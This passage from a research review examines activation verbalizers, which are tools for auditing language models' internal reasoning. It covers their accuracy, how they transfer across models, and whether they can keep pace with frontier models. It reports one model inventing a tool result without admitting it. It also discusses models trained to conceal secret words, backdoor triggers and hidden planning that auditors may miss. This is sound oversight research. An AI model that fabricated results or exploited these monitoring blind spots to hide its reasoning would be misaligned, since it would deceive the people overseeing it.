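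Denamganaï measured the difference between identifying an activation and explaining it, using the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He passed candidate descriptions to the reconstructor and compared the rebuilt vectors with the real activation. The NLA's own description produced a closer match than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. He then had a language model write versions of the NLA's description with one claim changed, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original produced a closer match than these versions only 60.2% of the time (chance is 50%), with a standard error of 6.7 points across 35 conversations.

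This is because the reconstructor is far more sensitive to wording than to whether a single claim is true. Making one claim false increased the angle between the rebuilt vector and the real one by 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. Substituting a description of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

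Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner warm-started an NLA on implausible descriptions. Its final FVE was 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of a normally trained NLA, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normally trained one.

Denamganaï's 60.2% may be too pessimistic. He assumes that the NLA's original descriptions are true, but NLAs often make false claims, and when one false claim replaces another, neither is correct. He also tested only one NLA, from the model that did worst in the mathematics study described earlier. All the claims he changed were about the conversation, so he did not directly test claims about the model's intentions. Even so, a larger NLA could reach a higher FVE by identifying activations more precisely, without its explanations becoming more reliable.

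### How a test loses headroom

Even a test that needs the activations today may stop needing them when models improve. Bazzani and Mossing provide an example with their test of latent knowledge, meaning information that a model picks up but can't or won't state when asked. They chose three traits of authors that help to predict the next word but that an assistant rarely has reason to mention:

- the age group of a blogger, from 901 posts
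- the period in which a book was written, from 996 excerpts dating from 1700 to 1920
- the native language of someone writing in English, from 849 essays and nine languages

They removed documents that gave the answer away. Qwen3-8B then guessed each trait once from the document and once from NLA descriptions of four to eight randomly chosen activations. They repeated this with 32 wordings of the question. For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document.

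This looks like a real gain over text, since the same model did the guessing both times. The gain doesn't prove that the information was privileged in the strict sense, because the document contained all the evidence. The NLA seems to have described something that Qwen3-8B had inferred but didn't report. The guessing model also had more material to work with, since the NLA produced eight descriptions for each activation.

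Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the documents alone, especially on the period and the native language. An NLA for a model that capable could score very well on this test and still add little to the model's own answers. Bazzani and Mossing expect the test to work only for models roughly as capable as Qwen3-8B. For stronger models, they recommend finding new traits that those models can't reliably state.

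If researchers keep the same questions for each generation of models, the text-only baseline rises towards the maximum. Replacing them with harder questions keeps the test meaningful for each model, but makes trends harder to track because the scores no longer measure the same thing.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A more practical way to measure the gain is to test whether a verbalizer helps someone who already has the transcript. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would this change your answer?*, using behaviours that models show without special training.

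In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts because of the parameter names. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

An automated pipeline found thousands of such behaviours and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims were still plausible, since each came from a hypothesis that had seemed worth testing.

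Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always had the transcript, and in some runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions for either target, Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-27B. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no difference, and neither did having another Claude model search overnight for better prompts and settings.

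The tools did influence the predictions. In the randomNum case, the NLA's output described the model as probably generating a random integer between min and max, which pointed towards the right explanation. But in other cases the output missed the cause or misled the predictor, which cancelled out the benefit. The descriptions usually mentioned the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the transcript already showed. For claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's output stated that the feature caused the behaviour only 0.6% of the time.

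Karvonen, Ong and colleagues warn in a blog post that the study differs from a real audit. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and a model may represent something like deceiving a grader more distinctly than these. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed, rather than what it would have done with another prompt. The researchers still think the tools can be valuable, but would treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the result may also arise because activations contain little information about what the model would do in other circumstances.

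There was no gain with either the 8B or the 27B target, so the result gives no sign that verbalizers become more useful as models grow. However, the predictors were far more capable than either target. A verbalizer might add more when the target is a frontier model, because no much stronger model is available to read its transcript.

### When accuracy rises but the gain falls

The following numbers are invented. Suppose we give an older verbalizer and a newer one the same test, each alongside an equally capable model that receives only the text.

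| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer's accuracy | 60% | 85% |
| Text-only baseline | 45% | 82% |
| Gain over text | 15 points | 3 points |
| Largest possible gain | 55 points | 18 points |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 27% | 17% |

The verbalizer's accuracy has risen by 25 points, but the accuracy of the text-only baseline, which gets no activations, has risen by 37. The verbalizer's higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that it reads activations better. The verbalizer has also become less useful on this test to an auditor who can read the transcript.

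Even a perfect verbalizer could gain only 18 points over the newer baseline, so the fall from 15 points to 3 doesn't prove that the verbalizer has become worse at reading activations. Dividing the actual gain by the possible gain corrects for this only roughly, because the questions that the text-only model still gets wrong may be the hardest ones or have faulty answer keys.

The gain also doesn't show which questions the verbalizer gets right. Out of 100 questions, the newer text-only model answers 82 correctly and the verbalizer 85. The verbalizer may have answered the same 82 plus three more, or it may have answered all 18 that the text-only model missed and 67 of the others. The gain is 3 points in both cases, but in the second the verbalizer supplies much that the text-only model lacks. Researchers can tell these cases apart by checking separately the questions that the text-only model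 got wrong, or by giving one reader both sources, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues did.

Detecting a small gain also requires a large test. With 400 questions and independent errors, the standard error of the difference between 85% and 82% is about 2.6 points, so a gain of 3 points could easily be noise. The older model's gain of 15 points is more than four standard errors.

Secret-word games like Taboo avoid the headroom problem. The secret isn't in the text, so the text-only baseline stays at chance however capable the reader is. Any change in the verbalizer's accuracy therefore changes its gain over the baseline equally.

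## Is a stronger verbalizer better than one built from the interpreted model?

A stronger verbalizer is not necessarily better than one built from the interpreted model. In the most direct test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to describe its own internals better than a 70-billion-parameter Llama learned to describe them. The larger model did much better once it had a good translation of the smaller one's activations, so much of the smaller model's advantage seems to come from compatible encoding. When the verbalizers all come from a different model family than the target, larger ones do better. A verbalizer also tends to keep working on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target. Training a new one on the fine-tuned model can give worse results, as it did for activation oracles asked to name a concept the model was hiding.

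### Moving activations between models

Each model learns its own encoding, and its activations may contain more or fewer numbers than another model's. A verbalizer that differs from its target therefore needs a mapping. For their experiments with two models, Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran both on the same texts and fitted a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_s \|A h_s + b - \bar h_s\|^2$$

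where $h_s$ is the smaller model's activation on text $s$ and $\bar h_s$ is the larger model's. They could then convert an activation from Vicuna 7B and insert it into Vicuna 13B. For predicting the smaller model's next word, insertion into the early layers of the larger model worked best.

Vicuna 13B generally described named entities from these activations better, whether the names were well known or obscure. Ghandeharioun and colleagues plot this improvement by layer but don't state its size. The improvement didn't carry over well to Pythia, where the smaller model was already the better verbalizer.

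Both sides of this comparison use the same target, so the improvement can't come from a more readable target. Some of it may still come from the larger model's greater factual knowledge.

*Meta-Models* (2024) instead uses a verbalizer smaller than its target, with Microsoft's phi-2 interpreting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers used example prompts to make Llama behave in a particular way, inserted its activations just after phi-2's embedding layer, and trained phi-2 to answer yes-or-no questions about the behaviour. To measure how much worse the smaller verbalizer performs, one would have to train Llama as a verbalizer on the same questions and compare the two.

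### Do models explain themselves better than others do?

The privileged access hypothesis predicts that a model can learn to describe its own activations better than another model can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) tested this by training several models to describe the same target, Llama-3.1-8B. The training examples were directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in the target's activations, with labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of them. For example, if a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right description is "city names".

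The verbalizer receives the direction in place of a word's embedding. Where the verbalizer's vectors didn't match the target's, the researchers added a linear projection and trained it with the verbalizer. For Llama-3.1-70B, they also tried a projection first trained separately on web text to convert the 8B model's activations into the 70B model's.

They tested the verbalizers on 1,550 new features, on ordinary activations, and on differences between activations from two contrasting sentences. A language model judged the feature descriptions against the features' labels. Ordinary activations and differences have no labels, so another model used each description to predict where in a text the vector would be active. The score is the correlation between this prediction and the vector's actual activity, multiplied by 100.

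| Verbalizer for Llama-3.1-8B | New features (judge) | Ordinary activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained projection at the start | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, separately trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
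| Copying the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with SelfIE, no training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The more capable verbalizer did not do better than the one built from the interpreted model. With the better projection, the 70B model came within about 2 points of the 8B model on new features, and the two tied when the researchers scored those features by correlation instead. On ordinary activations, which an auditor would usually have, the 70B model was still 16 points behind. It also scored lower there than the 8B model using SelfIE, which involves no training, although the SelfIE score is inflated because it takes the best of five attempts.

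The researchers trained only a small set of added weights in the 70B model, but this probably isn't the reason, because the 8B model scored about the same whether they trained it that way or updated all its weights.

Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B, described the newer model as well as the newer model described itself. Li, Guo and colleagues find that a verbalizer performs better when its activations are more similar to the target's. The advantage of using the interpreted model therefore seems to come more from this similarity than from self-knowledge. A linear projection can correct only some of the mismatch between two models' activations, so a better mapping might let the 70B model outperform the 8B one.

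A verbalizer more similar to the interpreted model also needs less training data. With 1,024 training features per layer, 0.8% of the full set, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final judge score and Qwen3-8B reached 35%. Some of the errors in these scores come from poor labels. When the researchers checked 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, they attributed only about 27 of the zeros to the verbalizer and more to poor labels.

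Two other tasks gave the same ordering with Qwen3-8B as the target:

- **Swapped activations.** The researchers replaced activations in a sentence like "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of". The verbalizer had to predict whether the target's answer would change, and to what. Qwen3-8B was exactly right 64% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 54%.
- **Removed hints.** The target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B". The verbalizer had to predict the effect of removing the hint. Qwen3-8B was right 83% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58%.

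Without training, Qwen3-8B scored 5% and 9%. The second task doesn't require reading activations. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen could do well by working out how it would answer the question, while Llama would have to learn from examples how Qwen answers. Both verbalizers have about 8 billion parameters, so these tasks don't test whether a more capable verbalizer can make up for being built from a different model than the one it interprets.

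*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found similar evidence in written explanations. It measured how much an explanation of a model's behaviour helps a third model predict that behaviour. A model's own explanations helped more than those from models in other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from access to the model's reasoning trace, but the Gemma 3 models also showed the advantage, and they don't produce a trace. This supports the hypothesis for behaviour but is only weak evidence about how well a model can describe an activation.

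### Larger verbalizers from another family

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tests verbalizer size more cleanly, because none of the verbalizers it compares is related to the target. The target is always Llama-3.1-8B, and the verbalizers are Qwen3 models of four sizes.

A small attention network, the adapter, converts one activation into a series of vectors that replace word embeddings in the verbalizer's prompt. In the first stage of training, the adapter learns to produce vectors from which the frozen verbalizer can reconstruct the target's input text, using about 469,000 passages of at most 64 tokens. In the second stage, the adapter and a small set of weights added to the verbalizer learn from about 950,000 questions about passages of this kind, such as "What was this person's profession?"

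The test has 1,500 questions. ROUGE-L measures how much wording an answer shares with the reference answer, and BERTScore measures similarity of meaning.

| Verbalizer for Llama-3.1-8B | Validation loss (lower is better) | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.917 | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.639 | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.563 | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.505 | 0.296 | 0.388 |
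| Llama-3.1-8B itself | – | 0.286 | 0.379 |

Larger verbalizers almost always did better. The researchers write that the 8B model was worse than the 4B one on every measure of its answers, but their figures show it doing worse only on BERTScore, by 0.001.

The largest Qwen model also scored about 0.01 higher than Llama's matched verbalizer on both measures, but the standard error of each average is roughly 0.007, so the two are best treated as level. Even so, an unrelated verbalizer did much better here than Li, Guo and colleagues found. The more elaborate adapter may have translated the activations better. The tasks also differ in that every question here is about the input text, so text inversion is enough to answer it.

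Some of the improvement with size would probably remain without the activations. In a control, the researchers gave the trained verbalizer no activations, and it did much worse on facts and summaries. But they didn't subtract the control's scores when comparing sizes, so the comparison can't show whether the activations contributed more at larger sizes.

The same study also tests a single verbalizer, Qwen3-4B, on different targets. ROUGE-L was 0.266 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.269 for Gemma-3-12B, 0.274 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.299 for Yi-1.5-34B. Neither the target's size nor its generation predicts this order well. The largest target was the easiest to interpret, but the 8B Llama model scored higher than the 12B Gemma model, and tripling the size of the Gemma target raised the score by only 0.003. Llama and Yi also scored higher than both Gemma 3 models despite being older.

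### Reusing a verbalizer on other models

Training a verbalizer for every new model is expensive. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that training one for a fine-tuned copy would cost more than the audit itself. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reduces the training needed by freezing a verbalizer already trained on one target model and training only a new adapter for the next.

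A Qwen3-4B verbalizer trained on Qwen activations scored 0.257 on ROUGE-L for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.274 when the researchers also trained it for Llama. In the other direction, the reused verbalizer scored slightly higher than the one trained for the target (0.260 against 0.254). Each target model and layer still needs its own trained adapter.

A smaller verbalizer also takes less compute to train. For a 12B target, one pass through both training stages took 14.3 GPU-hours with a 4B verbalizer and 33.6 with a matched one, and their validation losses differed by 0.059.

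Fine-tuned versions of a target often need no retraining at all. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues took the public NLAs for four models and applied them unchanged to 20 copies of each model, every copy trained to conceal a different secret word. They compared the change in FVE with how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

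$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{average squared distance between the copy's activation and the original's}}{\text{average squared distance of the original's activations from their mean}}$$

A shift of 0 means that fine-tuning did not change the activation, and a shift of 1 means that it moved the activation about as far as the activations for unrelated neutral prompts are from one another.

| Target model | Shift on secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
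|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

The NLA for the largest model, Llama, transferred worst. Llama's copies had moved furthest from the original, and its NLA also lost more FVE for a given shift than the others did. This could mean that transfer gets worse with scale, but Llama is the only model of its family and size in the comparison, and the test used only ten prompts of each kind. The NLAs for larger models started from a higher FVE, so even after the drop, the FVE of Llama's NLA is comparable to that of the NLA for the original Qwen model.

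The transfer fails after heavier training. Qwen2.5-Coder comes from the same base model as Qwen2.5-7B but was trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. The FVE on its activations was so low that Blasi Núñez and colleagues consider the original NLA unusable for it.

A good FVE doesn't guarantee a useful audit either. On three copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give harmful advice, an auditing agent averaged 2.67 out of 5 with the NLA and 3.18 with an activation oracle. Both scores were higher than the 1.80 averaged by an agent that could only talk to the models. The tool that combines Patchscopes with steering, which needs no trained verbalizer, scored highest at 3.55.

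### Blind spots from training on a fine-tuned model

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training a verbalizer on the fine-tuned model's own activations, the obvious remedy if transfer fails, can make it worse at reporting what an auditor wants to know.

The researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to conceal one of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). Some copies learned to give helpful hints without saying the word, and others learned to refuse requests for it. Half of the copies trained only on this task, and the other half also trained on ordinary conversations. The researchers then trained an activation oracle on each copy and another on the original Qwen3-8B, using the same training data and settings. They gave the oracles activations from the fine-tuned models' replies and asked for the secret word.

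These are the results for the copies that gave hints and had trained only on the secret-word task:

| What the oracle was trained on | Names the exact word | Names the word or something close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle with the most relevant training did worst. An oracle trained on a "leaf" model could still name other words better than "leaf", so it wasn't simply a bad oracle overall. When a target was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle also gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the opposite. All the oracles did worse on copies that had learned to refuse, and they differed less from one another.

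The information seems to reach the oracle but not appear in its answer. A linear probe could still identify the word from the oracle's late layers far more often than chance, but those layers no longer favoured the word as output. When the researchers removed the effects of oracle training from layers 18 to 23 only, the correct word became more probable again. The probe results are somewhat uncertain, because the probes on the target models may have recognised a particular fine-tuned copy instead of its word, and the probes inside the oracle could have the same weakness.

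A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore "leaf" as background. Every activation in its training carried a trace of the word, but that trace never made "leaf" the correct answer to a question. All the oracles started from the original Qwen3-8B, so they can't have inherited the habit of secrecy from the target's weights. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the secretive model might also inherit that habit, but the experiment doesn't test this.

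Bersia and Gaintseva used one base model, five words and one training method, so it isn't clear how common such blind spots are. Training on fine-tuned models can also help if it rewards the right answer. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from those of six copies fine-tuned to keep a word secret, and rewarded the NLA for naming each copy's word from the difference. On seven copies with other secret words, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B then named the word in 35.8% of its descriptions, up from 9.2%. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The subtraction removes what the two models have in common, and the reward trains the NLA to report the secret word, whereas nothing in the oracles' training encouraged mentioning it.

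### Separating the target from the verbalizer

A full test would take a small and a large model from one family and use each as both target and verbalizer. The table shows which combinations these experiments cover. "Small" and "large" are relative to the other models in the same experiment.

| | Small verbalizer | Large verbalizer | Comparing across the row isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small target** | Vicuna 7B with itself; Llama-3.1-8B with itself; Gemma-3-4B with itself or Qwen3-4B | Vicuna 7B with Vicuna 13B; Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.1-70B or Qwen3-14B | The verbalizer, for a small target |
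| **Large target** | Gemma-3-12B with Qwen3-4B; Llama-3.1-8B with phi-2 | Vicuna 13B with itself; Gemma-3-12B with itself | The verbalizer, for a large target |
| **Comparing down the column isolates** | The target, with a small verbalizer | The target, with a large verbalizer | |

Researchers have tested every combination of small and large targets with small and large verbalizers, but none of these experiments tests all four with the same model family, training and questions. The Vicuna experiment lacks the large target with the small verbalizer. The Gemma experiment lacks the small target with the large verbalizer, and its pairing of the large target with the small verbalizer uses a Qwen model.

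A missing cell matters because a matched pair has an advantage of its own. Suppose that a score starts at 50, a larger target adds 4 points, a larger verbalizer adds 6 and a match between the two adds 5. The scores would then be:

| | Small verbalizer | Large verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| **Small target** | 55 | 56 |
| **Large target** | 54 | 65 |

In the Vicuna experiment, the small verbalizer scored 55 on the small target and 54 on the large one, while the large verbalizer scored 56 and 65. The larger verbalizer therefore adds 1 point on the small target and 11 on the large one, an average of 6. The larger target lowers the score by 1 point with the small verbalizer and raises it by 9 with the large one, an average gain of 4. Without the 54, the larger verbalizer would seem to add only 1 point and the larger target 9.

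## What trend would keep verbalizers level with frontier models?

To stay level with frontier models, verbalizers must double the amount of unspoken reasoning they can reveal at least as often as those models double the amount they can do. Unspoken reasoning seems to be growing, and recent models differ widely on tests of it. Published verbalizer scores aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Longer training alone is unlikely to produce steady doubling in NLAs, because total training must double for each equal gain in reconstruction. Anthropic has used NLAs in audits of several frontier models, so building them for such models is feasible, but the audits don't measure how much the NLAs miss.

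### A condition for keeping pace

A model does some of its reasoning in writing and the rest in its activations. A verbalizer keeps up with frontier models if the share of this unwritten reasoning that it reveals at a fixed level of reliability stays the same or rises from one generation of models to the next.

One way to measure both amounts is by how long a person would take to solve the problem. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has used this measure to rate maths problems that models solve without written reasoning. Let $H$ be the length of problem, in human time, that the target solves half the time without written reasoning. Let $V$ be the length at which the verbalizer's description correctly shows, half the time, how the target reached its answer. If $H$ is 8 minutes and $V$ is 2 minutes, the share $V/H$ is 25%.

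Now suppose that $H$ doubles every $T_H$ months and $V$ doubles every $T_V$ months. After $t$ months,

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/T_H}, \qquad V(t) = V_0 \cdot 2^{t/T_V}$$

where $H_0$ and $V_0$ are the starting values. Dividing the second by the first gives the share:

$$S(t) = \frac{V(t)}{H(t)} = S_0 \cdot 2^{\,t\left(1/T_V - 1/T_H\right)}$$

The share holds steady if the exponent is zero and rises if it is positive. The exponent is zero or positive only if $1/T_V$ is at least $1/T_H$, so $T_V$ must be no longer than $T_H$.

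The doubling times in the next table are assumed, not measured. In every row, the share starts at 25%, and $H$ doubles every 8 months and so grows eightfold in two years.

| $V$ doubles every | Growth of $V$ in two years | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16-fold | 50% |
| 8 months | 8-fold | 25% |
| 9 months | 6.3-fold | 20% |
| 12 months | 4-fold | 12.5% |
| 24 months | 2-fold | 6% |

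A verbalizer with a doubling time of 12 months reveals four times as much after two years, but the share it reveals has halved. With a doubling time of 9 months, that share takes six years to halve.

A steady share is also a fairly weak standard. In the second row, the target's unspoken reasoning grows from 8 minutes to 64, and the part the verbalizer can't reveal grows from 6 minutes to 48. An auditor worried about a model hiding a plan of a certain complexity may care more about those 48 minutes than about the share. To keep the hidden part at 6 minutes, the verbalizer would have to reveal 91% of the reasoning.

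Reliability has to stay fixed because a verbalizer can describe more by guessing, or make fewer mistakes by saying less. Bazzani and Mossing encountered the second problem in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones throughout the training of a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The number of false claims fell, but apparently because the descriptions became vaguer. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA named Berkeley and Loyola, both wrong, while the NLA trained with the reward wrote of a "likely university setting". Applying the same reward for only the last 50 rounds made the claims more accurate with little extra vagueness. A comparison across model generations would therefore have to hold both specificity and the rate of false claims constant.

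### How fast does unspoken reasoning grow?

Greenblatt has also tested questions that chain several facts together. In a two-step question such as "When was the author of *Frankenstein* born?", the model has to identify Mary Shelley internally and write only the year. In his post for Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, he compares Claude Opus 4 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released about six months later. He ran each test with and without filler (counting from 1 to 300).

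| Model | Two steps | Two steps with filler | Three steps | Three steps with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The newer model did much better, scoring nearly five times as high on three-step questions with filler. This doesn't give a value for $T_H$, because two models from different companies aren't enough to establish a trend, and the scores measure accuracy rather than length of reasoning. The Gemini scores are also uncertain. Users can't switch off that model's written reasoning, so Greenblatt started its answer for it and counted any response that still returned reasoning as wrong. He warns that this could lower its scores, and that there is a small chance they are much too high.

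In the filler experiments, the numbers from 1 to 300 contain nothing about the question, but they give the model about 300 extra positions at which to compute. If the model spreads its computation over them, the activation just before the answer may hold only the end result. An NLA that writes 500 tokens per activation would need about 150,000 tokens to describe 300 positions, for one question that the target answers in a word or two.

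Planning is another form of unspoken reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied it in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and tested only the behaviour of the 32B model. They count a model as planning only if it represents a later word and that representation causes it both to write the word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit it (backward planning).

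One of their tasks is to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and a model that picks "an" over the more common "a" has probably already chosen the noun. All the models were right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "a". The two smallest always chose "a", so they got every "an" case wrong. Accuracy on "an" rose through the 4B and 8B models and passed 80% at 14B, and only models of that size or larger succeeded consistently.

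The smaller models often got the later word right. When told that there were five dogs and four left, models below 14B correctly gave the number remaining as one, but wrote things like "there are 1 dog". Hanna and Ameisen also found features for words such as "accountant", even in models that did poorly. Switching these features off made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying their strength by five made "an" much more likely where the model had previously got it wrong, including in the 4B and 8B models. Those models seem to have had the beginnings of the mechanism without using it reliably.

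Longer plans were rarer. Given 985 opening lines of couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time, but they didn't shape the rest of the line to lead up to it. Claude Haiku 3.5 does, according to earlier Anthropic research. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the Qwen models towards particular words in prose, both kinds of planning increased with model size, forward planning faster.

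These results relate planning to size rather than time, so they don't give a doubling time either. But they suggest that planning ability may grow unevenly. Planning can go from unreliable to reliable between one model size and the next, and a verbalizer that had kept pace until then could suddenly have much more to report. Qwen3-8B, the target in many verbalizer experiments, is just below the size where this happens, so good results on it are weak evidence about how verbalizers would do on models that plan consistently.

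Hanna and Ameisen's definition also affects what should count towards $V$. They point out that researchers can often predict a model's later words from its activations even when the model isn't planning, for example when it is writing 0, 2, 4, 6. A description that mentions "accountant" shows that the model represents the word, but the model may not be using it. To count it as revealed reasoning, researchers would have to change the representation and check that the output changes as expected.

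### Why general capability scores are a poor substitute

Overall indices of model capability are poorly suited to estimating $T_H$, even though they cover many models and go back years, because most of their benchmarks let models reason in writing and some let them use tools. A developer can raise a model's score by training it to write longer and better chains of thought, without changing what it can do when it doesn't write out its reasoning. That would even help an auditor, because more of the reasoning would be visible.

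General ability can also be a poor guide to unspoken reasoning within a single task. The smaller Qwen3 models could do the subtraction about the dogs but couldn't use the result one word ahead. Opus 4 nearly doubled its score on two-step questions when Greenblatt added filler, although its value on any general index would be the same both times.

If a model's index rises from 60 to 70, we can't tell how much more reasoning it does, because the index has no natural zero. Doubling times make sense for minutes of human work or numbers of reasoning steps, but not for most composite scores.

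### What else grows

A larger target model usually has wider activations and more layers. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* takes activations from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation, so the total for each token rises from about 131,000 numbers to 655,000. The information probably grows more slowly, since each layer's activation is a running total that includes most of the one before. Still, an NLA that receives a single layer's activation gets 1/32 of the smaller model's numbers and 1/80 of the larger model's.

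The length of the description doesn't grow with the target model. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained write at most about 500 tokens per activation, and Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs for Qwen3-8B write at most 150. If describing one step of reasoning clearly takes 25 tokens, 500 tokens can cover 20 steps. Once the target regularly performs more than 20 steps at one position, a verbalizer can't describe them all clearly, however accurately it reads the activation, though it might summarise them.

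Researchers could allow longer descriptions, but the length limit helps stop an NLA from copying out the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that complete copying is impossible in their setup because they train on activations from texts longer than the maximum description length. A higher limit would weaken this safeguard and require more compute.

Transcripts are also getting longer, particularly when models work as agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to describe every token of a transcript beyond about 10,000 tokens, a length that already requires around 5 million tokens of description. For longer transcripts, they have to choose sections or sample positions, and a sample can easily miss something brief. Suppose a model's suspicion of being tested shows at 50 positions. A random sample of 50 positions has about a 40% chance of including at least one of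 them in a 5,000-token reply, but only a 5% chance in a 50,000-token reply.

Averaging neighbouring activations is a cheaper way to cover a long transcript. With windows of 256 tokens, 40 descriptions are enough for 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the averages still contain what an auditor wants, and the answer depended on how widely the information was spread:

- In the Taboo game, descriptions mentioned the secret word mainly at the start of the assistant's turn, so wider windows diluted it and the NLA found it less often.
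- In another test, Qwen3-8B had to look something up with a broken tool and invented the answer without admitting it. Signs of the invention appeared throughout the made-up passage. Wider windows therefore helped until they extended beyond that passage.

Training an NLA on windows of different widths improved its results on wide windows, and it still did about as well on single activations in most tests. This considerably reduces the work needed to cover a transcript. It also means that a short, isolated thought in a long transcript would be the easiest kind to miss.

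Some content may be impossible to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, which behaves differently when a hidden trigger appears in its input. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other techniques can detect it. If 20% of a model's unspoken reasoning were like this, no verbalizer could reveal more than 80%, and that limit would fall if the fraction grew with scale. The researchers call the concern speculative and report no sign of the problem in their audits so far, but an audit that relies on verbalizers is poorly suited to detecting it.

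### What verbalizers cost to train

Training an activation oracle takes little compute, and the amount has grown roughly in proportion to model size. The oracles in the table come from Karvonen and colleagues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA for a day and a half on sixteen H100s.

| Verbalizer | Chip-hours | Chip-hours per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle for Qwen3-8B | 10 (H100) | 1.3 |
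| Oracle for Llama-3.3-70B | 90 (H200) | 1.3 |
| NLA for Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning only | 576 (H100) | 21 |

The chips and number formats differ, so the match between the two oracles is only approximate. Both learned from the same examples, which total about 65 million tokens. Llama's pretraining used about 15 trillion tokens, more than 200,000 times as many. If the same number of examples is enough for larger targets, training an oracle will still cost very little for any company that can afford to train the target. But nobody has shown that it is enough, and a target that does more unspoken reasoning may well need more varied questions.

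The NLA took about 17 times as many chip-hours per parameter as the oracles, even without counting its warm start. Over that run, its FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71. Since FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps $n$, we can estimate what further gains would cost:

$$\text{FVE}(n) \approx a + b \log_2 n$$

Here $b$ is the gain from each doubling of $n$. As an illustration, assume that the Gemma run's gain of 0.33 was spread evenly over ten doublings, from 1 step to about 1,000. Then $b$ is 0.033. (The 800-step run for Qwen3.6-27B mentioned earlier would give 0.026 on the same assumption.) Continuing along this line would require:

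| FVE | Total H100-hours | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 576 | 1.5 days |
| 0.74 | 1,152 | 3 days |
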